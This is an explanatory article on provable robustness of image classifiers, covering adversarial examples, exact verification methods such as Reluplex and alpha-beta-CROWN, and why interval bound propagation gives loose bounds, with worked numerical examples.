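# Why provably robust deep networks are hard to train directly, and how randomized smoothing avoids the problem

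## What a robustness guarantee is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It is provably robust at an input if there is a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a stated size alters the class assigned to that input. Researchers began to look for such proofs after 2013, when they found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make deep neural networks misclassify it. Proofs about deep networks themselves either take a great deal of computation or are rather weak. Randomized smoothing, a technique from 2018 and 2019, avoids this problem by giving a guarantee for a different classifier, which takes a majority vote of the network's answers on noisy copies of the input.

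### Classifiers, networks and perturbations

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a list of numbers x, and returns a label. In the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset, each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so x contains 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The label is one of ten, such as "cat" or "truck". ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has a thousand labels.

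Most work on provable robustness concerns ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network takes a vector z from the previous layer, computes Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of offsets, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. This last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and each entry it acts on is called a neuron. The final layer omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are on labelled examples.

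*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible perturbation, found by maximising a network's error, could make the network misclassify an image. The same perturbation could also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify it. Such a perturbation, δ, is called an adversarial perturbation, and adding it to an input x gives an adversarial example, x + δ. Random changes rarely produce an adversarial example, so an attacker has to search for one, usually by following the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value.

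Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how one measures it. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example, in which changes of at most 0.007 per value made a network label a panda as a gibbon. That limit corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image encoding. Benchmarks on CIFAR-10 usually allow 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

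The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it allows a large change in a few places or a small change in many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an l2 length of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. The two norms can differ widely for the same perturbation. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 1.74.

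### The distance to a different answer

The robust radius at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. There is a formula for this radius when the classifier is linear and has two classes. Such a classifier computes the score w·x + b for an input x, where w is a vector of weights and b is a number, and returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the classes.

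A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·δ is at most ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, so no δ can bring the score to zero unless its length is at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. A perturbation of exactly that length does bring it to zero, namely −(w·x + b)w / ‖w‖², which runs straight from x to the boundary. The robust radius in the l2 norm is therefore

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the length of w is 5, so the radius is 20/5 = 4. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.6, 0.8), and every point less than 4 away from x gets the same label as x.

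For the l-infinity norm, the same argument works with a different denominator, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This sum grows with the number of pixels, so many tiny changes that push the score the same way can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, the error rate rose to 99%.

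No comparable formula exists for a deep network. A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same neurons stay at zero, and the formula above still applies there. But as x moves, neurons switch on and off, and each pattern of active neurons has its own linear function and boundary. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the nearest input that changes the answer may lie in any of the corresponding regions. Deciding exactly whether the answer changes within a given distance is NP-complete, which roughly means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

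One can still use the formula to estimate the robust radius. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an algorithm that replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The perturbations it finds are on average at most about a fifth the size of those from the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. But the algorithm is greedy, and *DeepFool* notes that it may miss the smallest perturbation, so the length of the one it finds is only an upper bound on the robust radius. A guarantee requires a lower bound, and a proved lower bound is called a certified radius.

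### Robust, provably robust and correct

Robustness, provable robustness, and correctness are different properties. A classifier is robust at an input if its robust radius there is large, whether or not anyone knows the radius. It is provably robust there if someone can compute a large certified radius. It is correct there if it predicts the true label.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) stresses that a network's robustness and our ability to prove it are logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even if we have no way to prove it. The linear model for 3s and 7s has the opposite problem. We know its radius exactly at every input, but that radius is nearly always too small to be useful.

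A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A program that labels every image "cat" provably has an infinite robust radius at every input, but it is right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images. If a classifier is wrong at x, a certified radius of 0.5 means that it gives the same wrong label everywhere within 0.5 of x. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true label when the classifier is used, and no current method comes close to that.

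Researchers judge classifiers on test images with known labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it gets right with a certified radius of at least r. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 50 of those 80 have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50%. If 12 of the 20 misclassified images also have a certified radius of at least 0.5, they don't count toward certified accuracy, because the classifier gets them wrong.

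### Why tested defences were not enough

The obvious way to make a network robust is to train it on adversarial examples. In its modern form, due to Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2018), adversarial training looks for weights that minimise the average over the training images of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ),

the worst loss that any perturbation of size up to ε can cause. Nobody can compute that maximum for a deep network, so an attack stands in for it. The usual choice is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point within ε of x, takes a step that increases the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has gone too far, and repeats. The loss it reaches can only be equal to or below the true maximum. Training therefore pushes down the worst case that the attack happened to find, and a worse one may remain.

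In an early example of how this can go wrong, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on examples from their one-step attack and cut its error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Attackers responded with multi-step methods, and *Position* (2025) cites this exchange as typical of the field.

Many other defences did much worse than adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without proofs from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, for example with a processing step that has no derivative or with random changes to the input. This stops attacks that follow the gradient but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. The researchers replaced the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation, or averaged the gradient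 over the randomness, and attacked again. Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partially.

Defences kept failing even after testing improved. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen of these defences and got around every one, mostly with simpler attacks than the defences' creators had tried. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues believed that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Five years later, the best ensemble of AI agents in the published version of *AutoAdvExBench* broke 37% of a set of real research defences without human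 help, using models that are now well out of date.

Tested defences still have value. Madry's adversarial training was one of the two defences in the 2018 study that did not rely on spoiled gradients, and the attacks there did not refute the claims made for it. Adversarial training has also improved a great deal. The most robust CIFAR-10 network compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and still labels 75.28% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255 per value. But the defended networks in that category are less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.59 percentage points.

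But 75.28% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it and no attack can raise it. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful perturbation is enough to break a defence, while establishing a defence requires showing that none exists. Searching can't show this, because the set of permitted changes to an image is too large to check completely. A certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds against any attack, including future ones, as long as the perturbation keeps to the norm and radius in the proof.

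### Exact and conservative verification

Methods that supply such proofs differ in what one may conclude when they fail. An exact method, which the literature also calls complete, always decides correctly whether a perturbation of a given size can change the answer. A conservative method, or one that is "sound but incomplete", never certifies falsely but may fail to certify an input that is robust. Suppose that the true robust radius at some input is 0.30, and that a particular conservative method can prove only 0.12. The results at different radii might look like this:

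| Radius in question | Exact method | Conservative method | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | robust | robust | finds nothing |
| 0.20 | robust | no certificate | finds nothing |
| 0.31 | not robust | no certificate | may find nothing |
| 0.50 | not robust | no certificate | probably finds an example |

When a conservative method returns no certificate, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to prove that it is, and the result does not show which. Similarly, when an attack finds nothing, either the input is robust or the attack is too weak. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks as overestimating the true robustness and proofs as underestimating it. An exact method removes the gap between these estimates by computing the true robustness.

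Interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in the network, is a conservative method, and both Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues classify it that way. People sometimes mistakenly call it exact, perhaps because it involves no sampling and is sound, meaning that its bounds always hold. But the bounds can be so wide that a robust input gets no certificate.

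According to Li and colleagues, exact methods can confirm that small networks with strong adversarial training are highly robust, while most conservative methods cannot certify much robustness for such networks. Conservative methods therefore often fail to prove robustness that a network has, but exact methods become too slow on large networks.

There are two ways to deal with this problem. One is to keep trying to prove that the network itself is robust, with faster exact methods, with tighter bounds, or by training or designing the network so that bounds that are quick to compute work well on it. The other is to leave the network alone and build another classifier from it whose robustness is easier to prove. Randomized smoothing takes the second approach. Its smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. The certificate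 applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be as fragile as before.

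## Exact verification of a trained network

A verifier checks a ReLU network around an input x using the margin, which is the score of the class that the network predicts at x, minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust within a given distance of x if the margin stays above zero at every input within that distance. This is hard to check because ReLUs can switch on or off as the input changes.

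Many ReLUs are linear throughout the permitted region. If a neuron's input is positive throughout the region, the neuron passes it on unchanged, and if the input is negative throughout, the neuron outputs zero. Verification is hard because of undecided neurons, which are on for some permitted inputs and off for others. Only these neurons add to the number of linear cases, which is at most 2ⁿ for n undecided neurons.

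### Splitting a neuron into two cases

Take a network with one input x and two neurons, which computes

y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x)

and returns class A if y is greater than −0.5 and class B otherwise. We want to know whether it returns A for every x from −1 to 1, or in other words whether it is robust at x = 0 to changes of up to 1.

The input to relu(x + 1) runs from 0 to 2. It is never negative, so we can replace this neuron with x + 1. The input to relu(x) runs from −1 to 1, so this neuron is undecided and we split it:

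- If x ≤ 0, then relu(x) = 0 and y = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1.
- If x ≥ 0, then relu(x) = x and y = (x + 1) − x = 1.

The true range of y is therefore [0, 1]. Its lowest value is above −0.5, so the network is robust.

One split was enough here, but each further undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Thirty can produce up to about a billion cases, and 300 up to about 10⁹⁰. Some of these cases are impossible because their constraints contradict each other, but ruling them out takes some computation.

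### Hardness in the worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether there is an input that satisfies some linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. Robustness in the l-infinity norm fits this form. The input must lie within the permitted distance, and another class must score at least as high as the predicted one.

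The idea of the proof is to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. This is a standard NP-complete problem, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Let the network's inputs be the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the network computes

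1 − relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

This equals 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 in every other case. The network then adds the results for all m clauses, and the sum is m exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle.

However, the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, each clause gives 1, so any formula seems to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added extra neurons to exclude such values, but the constraint printed in their appendix still allows ½. One way to fix this is to add relu(x − ½) + relu(½ − x) to the sum for each variable x. This term is the distance from x to ½, so between 0 and 1 it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. With k variables, the total can then reach m + k/2 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Suppose the network returns class B when the total reaches m + k/2, and class A otherwise. Then it is robust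 at (½, …, ½) to changes of up to ½ per input exactly when the formula has no solution.

This network has a single hidden layer, so the hardness does not depend on depth. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer every such question in time polynomial in the network's size. This is a worst-case result, so a trained network may be much easier to verify than the artificial networks built from logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Often, after Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, the constraints settled the rest.

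Even so, some checks were slow, and the time depended heavily on the radius. At one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A larger region usually leaves more neurons undecided.

Finding a radius close to the true one is also hard in the worst case, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Let r₀ be the true robust radius and r a smaller radius that an algorithm can prove. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that the ratio r₀/r is at most 0.99 ln n for every ReLU network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that bound is about 9. The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible, which is known to be hard to approximate.

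The theorem applies to the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the input values. Like the result of Katz and colleagues, it concerns the worst case. In the same work, Weng and colleagues introduced a fast method that, on small trained networks, proved radii within a factor of two to three of the exact ones and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

### Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

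Exact verifiers try to avoid checking every case one by one, commonly by writing the network as a mixed-integer program. A linear program minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, and fast algorithms can solve it. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, which makes it much harder to solve.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the encoding. Suppose that a neuron's input v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and call its output z. The program has a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and four constraints:

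z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ v − l(1 − a).

The constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly, because the second and fourth force z to equal v when a = 1, and the first and third force z to be 0 when a = 0.

A neuron that is always on or always off needs no such variable, so finding tight bounds l and u first makes verification faster. Tjeng and colleagues start with quick, rough bounds and compute slower, tighter ones only for neurons that remain undecided. They also compute the bounds over the permitted region alone rather than over all possible images, which cut the average check from 58 seconds to 3.5 on one classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

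The program then goes to a solver that uses branch and bound, which works as follows:

1. Let each variable a take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Its solution is a lower bound on the margin, because the relaxed constraints allow everything that the real network can do and some things that it cannot.
2. If the lower bound is above zero, the region contains no adversarial example, and the work on it is finished.
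3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input that the linear program found. If the label changes, this input is an adversarial example and the search is over.
4. If the label does not change, pick an undecided neuron and split the region in two, with the neuron on in one part and off in the other. Repeat the steps on each part.

Each split replaces a relaxed neuron with an exact one, which tightens the bounds. Once a branch has no undecided neurons left, its linear program is exact, so the method always gives the right answer eventually. In the worst case, it must check 2ⁿ branches.

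The number of splits needed depends on how tight the bounds are. In the small example above, l = −1 and u = 1 for the neuron relu(x), so the fourth constraint becomes z ≤ x + 1 − a. Since y = x + 1 − z, this gives y ≥ a ≥ 0, so the relaxed program proves robustness without any split. Simple interval arithmetic gives only y ≥ −1, so it needs the split on relu(x) to finish the proof. Tighter bounds take longer to compute but can greatly reduce the number of branches.

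On the digit classifier, at least half of the images needed no branching. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any previous exact verifier had handled. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues cited this size as the limit of exact methods and added that networks this large could be verified only if their training had made them less expressive.

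### What verifiers can handle now

The leading verifier today is alpha-beta-CROWN, which also uses branch and bound but computes its bounds differently. For an undecided neuron with input v between l and u, the ReLU lies below the line u(v − l)/(u − l) and above the line s·v, for any slope s from 0 to 1. The verifier replaces the neuron with these two lines and works back through the layers until it has a linear function of the network's input that is never greater than the margin. The minimum of this function over a range of pixel values is easy to find, since each pixel goes to one end of its range. The "alpha" part adjusts the slopes to make the bound as high as possible, and the "beta" part accounts for the splits made so far. The method runs efficiently on graphics processors.

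Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well current tools do under time limits. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks (94%). A task counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a real counterexample in time. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. The table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

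| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

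In 2017, Reluplex sometimes ran for days on these same aircraft networks. The VGG-16 result is well beyond the old limit of 100,000 activations, but it covers only 18 tasks, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and alpha-beta-CROWN left 77 of their 200 tasks unsolved. Another tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200, though the organisers counted ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. The percentages are also weak evidence about results on ordinary test images, because the transformer and residual-network tasks exclude most of the images that simpler methods could already verify.

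Tests on six image classifiers give a better picture of routine use. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, had trained these networks specifically to be verifiable. He ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 5%. The share of unfinished checks was 14% for the network with the highest clean accuracy. The unfinished checks alone took more than 800 hours of computing time.

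An exact method that runs out of time gives no answer, so in practice it behaves like a conservative one, as Tjeng and colleagues point out. A smaller problem is that the proofs assume exact arithmetic, while most of the programs use rounded numbers and may contain bugs. The organisers counted one incorrect result from alpha-beta-CROWN in 2026.

### Why training cannot use an exact verifier

Exact verification could in principle be built into training to compute the worst-case loss that robust training tries to reduce, so that the network learns to pass the check. But even if verification takes only seconds or minutes per image, it would have to run for every training example at every step.

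MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a hundred passes through them would require six million checks. Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per check on average, and at that rate the six million would take about eight months on one machine. Their network was small and had already been trained to be easy to verify. Each check also gave only a yes-or-no answer, whereas training needs the worst-case loss, which is harder to compute.

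The verifier also can't save much work by reusing earlier results. A proof applies to one particular set of weights, and every training step changes them. The bounds on the neurons may then no longer hold, and different neurons may be undecided, so the verifier has to prove everything again. Even one exact check per finished network can take too much computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found it infeasible to run complete verification for every training configuration they tried, and chose among them using bounds that take less computation.

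Training methods therefore replace the worst-case loss with an estimate. Adversarial training estimates it with an attack, while certified training uses a provable upper bound, which may be too high but still gives a guarantee. This bound must be quick enough to compute at every training step, and interval bound propagation is the most widely used method.

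## Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies interval arithmetic, a method for calculating with ranges of numbers, to a neural network. It computes its bounds in a single pass from the input to the class scores. Unlike an exact verifier, it never splits a neuron into cases or goes back to improve a bound.

### The algorithm

A box is a set of points in which each coordinate can take any value in its own range, whatever the other coordinates are. The images within ε of x in the l-infinity norm form a box with centre μ = x and half-width r = ε in every coordinate. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, carry this box through the network as follows:

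1. At an affine layer, replace the centre μ with Wμ + b and the half-width r with |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed.
2. At a ReLU, apply the ReLU to both end points, so that the interval from μ − r to μ + r becomes the interval from relu(μ − r) to relu(μ + r).
3. After the last layer, compare the lowest possible score of the true class with the highest possible score of each other class. If the true class still wins, the input has a certificate.

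The half-width is calculated with the absolute values of the weights in W because an attacker can choose the direction of each change. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b, where a and b both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The centre is 2 − 3 = −1, and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. The neuron reaches the upper end, −0.5, when a is 1.1 and b is 0.9.

The comparison in the last step can fail even when the prediction is robust. If two classes have scores 3h + 1 and 3h, and h lies between 0 and 1, the first class always scores 1 higher. But its lowest score is 1 and the second class's highest score is 3, so the comparison fails. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the two formulas first and bound the difference, which gave a small but consistent improvement in their experiments.

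An affine layer needs one matrix multiplication for the centre and one for the half-width, so propagating the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small digit classifier, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass through the training data with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP.

### Lost dependencies

The small network from the previous section, y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), has a true range of [0, 1] for x from −1 to 1, and it is robust because y stays above −0.5. IBP computes these intervals:

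| Quantity | Interval |
|---|---|
| x + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x | [−1, 1] |
| relu(x + 1) | [0, 2] |
| relu(x) | [0, 1] |
| y | [−1, 2] |

The lower bound on y is −1, which is below −0.5, so IBP gives no certificate.

y can equal −1 only if relu(x + 1) = 0, which requires x = −1, and relu(x) = 1, which requires x = 1. IBP allows this impossible combination because it stores only a range for each neuron, not the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. Every interval in the table except the last is exact.

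The neurons in a layer of an image classifier often depend on many of the same pixels, so the bounds can loosen in the same way at layer after layer. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-input example in which the margin never falls below 0.3, but the IBP lower bound on it is −0.6.

### Growth with depth

Suppose each layer of a network rotates the plane by 45 degrees. Rotation preserves distances, so it cannot enlarge a perturbation. But every entry of the rotation matrix is 1/√2 or −1/√2, so each row of |W| adds up to √2, and IBP multiplies the half-width by √2. A square turned by 45 degrees stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. The next layer rotates this whole box, including the corners that no input can reach.

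After ten layers, the half-width of the bounding box has grown by a factor of (√2)¹⁰ = 32. But the true set is the original square again, because ten 45-degree turns add up to one and a quarter full turns.

Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, trace it to a 1966 book by Ramon Moore and show that it can make the box grow even when each step shrinks distances. In their example, each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shortens all distances by about 15%. The true set stays bounded, but IBP multiplies the box's half-width by 1.2 at each step, so the box grows without limit.

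None of these examples of wrapping contains a ReLU. For a stack of purely linear layers, as Mao and colleagues show, the tightest possible box has half-width

|W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| r,

while IBP gives

|W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| r.

IBP takes the absolute value of every matrix entry before multiplying, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel as they would if the matrices were multiplied first. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the tightest possible half-width to the IBP half-width. It is 1 when the IBP box is as tight as possible and close to 0 when the box is much too large.

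### Wide layers and random weights

The problem is worse in wide layers, because each neuron sums more terms that should partly cancel. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, analysed random orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances as rotations do. With n neurons per layer, each layer multiplies the IBP half-width by about √(2n/π). For 500 neurons this factor is about 18, so ten layers widen the box by a factor of about three trillion. The tightest box around the true set is only about 18 times as wide as the original, however many layers there are.

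ReLUs reduce the growth but don't stop it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how much the intervals widen at each layer of a network that has not yet been trained. If each neuron has n inputs and the weights are random and symmetric around zero, the average width grows by a factor of

(n/2) × (average absolute weight).

The n comes from adding up n inputs, and the ½ comes from the ReLU, which on average removes half the width. With Xavier initialisation, a common way of choosing the starting weights, the factor is √n/4. In one of the networks that Shi and colleagues used, n ranges from 27 in the first layer to 32,768 in a later one:

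| Inputs per neuron | Growth in width |
|---|---|
| 27 | 1.30 |
| 576 | 6.00 |
| 1,152 | 8.48 |
| 32,768 | 45.25 |

A network with one layer of each size would widen the intervals about 3,000-fold. Kaiming initialisation, which is meant to keep ordinary signals at a steady size in ReLU networks, makes the intervals grow even faster, by a factor of more than 100 in the largest layer. A signal can stay steady while its bounds grow because the positive and negative terms in a typical weighted sum partly cancel, whereas the interval widths add up.

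Shi and colleagues proposed smaller starting weights that make the growth factor exactly 1. This keeps the numbers manageable at the start of training, but it doesn't tighten the bounds relative to the true set, which smaller weights also shrink. Mao and colleagues proved that the tightness of a random linear network does not depend on the scale of its weights. For a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons, the tightness is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially as layers are added.

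### Relaxations that keep more information

Other conservative methods also replace each undecided ReLU with a simpler set of possible outputs, called a relaxation. But they keep some of the information that IBP discards about how neurons depend on the input or on each other.

A zonotope method writes each neuron as a linear function of the inputs, plus an error term for each undecided ReLU. In the small network, relu(x + 1) is simply x + 1, and relu(x) always lies between x/2 and x/2 + ½. The method therefore writes relu(x) as x/2 + ¼ + e/4, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Subtraction gives

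y = x/2 + ¾ − e/4,

which lies between 0 and 1.5. Part of the x in one neuron has cancelled against the x in the other, and the lower bound of 0 is enough to prove robustness. Krukowski and colleagues note that such methods lose nothing at all on linear layers, so they avoid the wrapping effect of the rotations completely.

CROWN, the forerunner of alpha-beta-CROWN, bounds each ReLU with the same pair of lines, but a fixed rule sets the slope of the lower one. Linear programming can use both lower limits of the ReLU at once. If the neuron's input v lies between l and u, its output z satisfies

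z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

These constraints form a triangle, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph of the ReLU between l and u. A semidefinite program also includes variables for the products of pairs of neuron values, so it can represent some of the ways neurons vary together.

| Method | What it keeps | Main cost | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | two numbers per neuron | two forward passes | [−1, 2] |
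| Zonotope | a linear function of the inputs, plus error terms | larger matrices at each layer | [0, 1.5] |
| CROWN | a line above and a line below each ReLU | working back through all earlier layers | [0, 2] |
| Linear program | the whole triangle | an optimisation for each bound on each neuron | [0, 1] |
| Semidefinite program | products of neuron values | practical only for smaller networks | [0, 1] |

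CROWN's upper bound is looser than the zonotope's here because its standard rule uses the line z = 0 as the lower bound on the ReLU. Tuning the slope of that line, as alpha-beta-CROWN does, brings the upper bound down to the true value of 1.

Using the extra information takes much more computation. One pass through the training data for the digit classifier took 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with an earlier method by Eric Wong and colleagues, even with an approximation to speed it up. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) classes the relaxation behind that method as equivalent to a zonotope.

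### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of relaxation methods shares a limit on how far it can close the gap between provable and true robustness. IBP, zonotopes, CROWN and several methods based on dual optimisation problems all relax each ReLU separately, and none of them can give a better bound than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every neuron.

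Salman and colleagues then solved this best linear program exactly, including a separate optimisation for the bounds on each hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of the networks was an ordinarily trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They bounded its error rate when each pixel value could change by up to 0.02:

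| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack | error rate at least 10.06% |
| Exact verifier, up to an hour per problem | error rate between 10.16% and 13.48% |
| Best linear program | error rate at most 26.41% |
| Fast approximation to the linear program | error rate at most 35.11% |

Even the best linear program fails to certify at least 13% of the images that the network classifies robustly at this radius. In a separate test on ten MNIST images, the certified radii for ordinary and adversarially trained networks were typically 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest adversarial perturbation an attack found. Some of that difference may be due to the attack, but the exact results above show that the relaxation causes much of the gap in error rates.

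A network with two inputs shows where the loss comes from. Let a and b lie between −1 and 1, and let

p = relu(a + b) and q = relu(a − b).

The largest possible value of p + q is 2. The input to each ReLU runs from −2 to 2, so the triangles give p ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 and q ≤ (a − b)/2 + 1. Adding these gives p + q ≤ a + 2, which is at most 3, compared with the IBP bound of 4. When a = 1 and b = 0, the triangles allow both neurons to be 1.5, although each actually equals 1.

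A constraint on both neurons together, p + q ≤ a + 1, recovers the true maximum. Verifiers that use such constraints get past the barrier but take much longer to run. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes adding them for only a few neurons, chosen by rules of thumb for where single-neuron bounds are too loose.

A method can also get past the barrier while still treating each neuron separately. The triangle depends only on the sum that enters the ReLU, but constraints can also use the separate inputs. Here p ≤ 1 + b and q ≤ 1 − b, which again give p + q ≤ 2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops tighter single-neuron constraints and a fast method that beats the best possible triangle-based one. The barrier therefore limits triangle-based methods rather than all fast verification. It doesn't apply to semidefinite programs either.

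### Results on trained networks

Training a network does not by itself make its IBP bounds tight. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 in a four-layer CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 2/255, meaning that the IBP box was about a thousand times wider than necessary. They measured this for extremely small perturbations, where no ReLU switches on or off, so all of the excess width came from terms that IBP did not allow to cancel. Training the same architecture to minimise the IBP bound raised the tightness to 0.80 but reduced clean accuracy from 81.2% to 63.0%.

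Jovanović and colleagues compared the methods on one ordinarily trained MNIST network. For each method, they plotted the share of images it could certify at each radius and used the area under the curve as a score. IBP scored 0.73, the zonotope method 3.00 and CROWN 3.36. IBP can therefore certify some images at very small radii, at least on a digit classifier.

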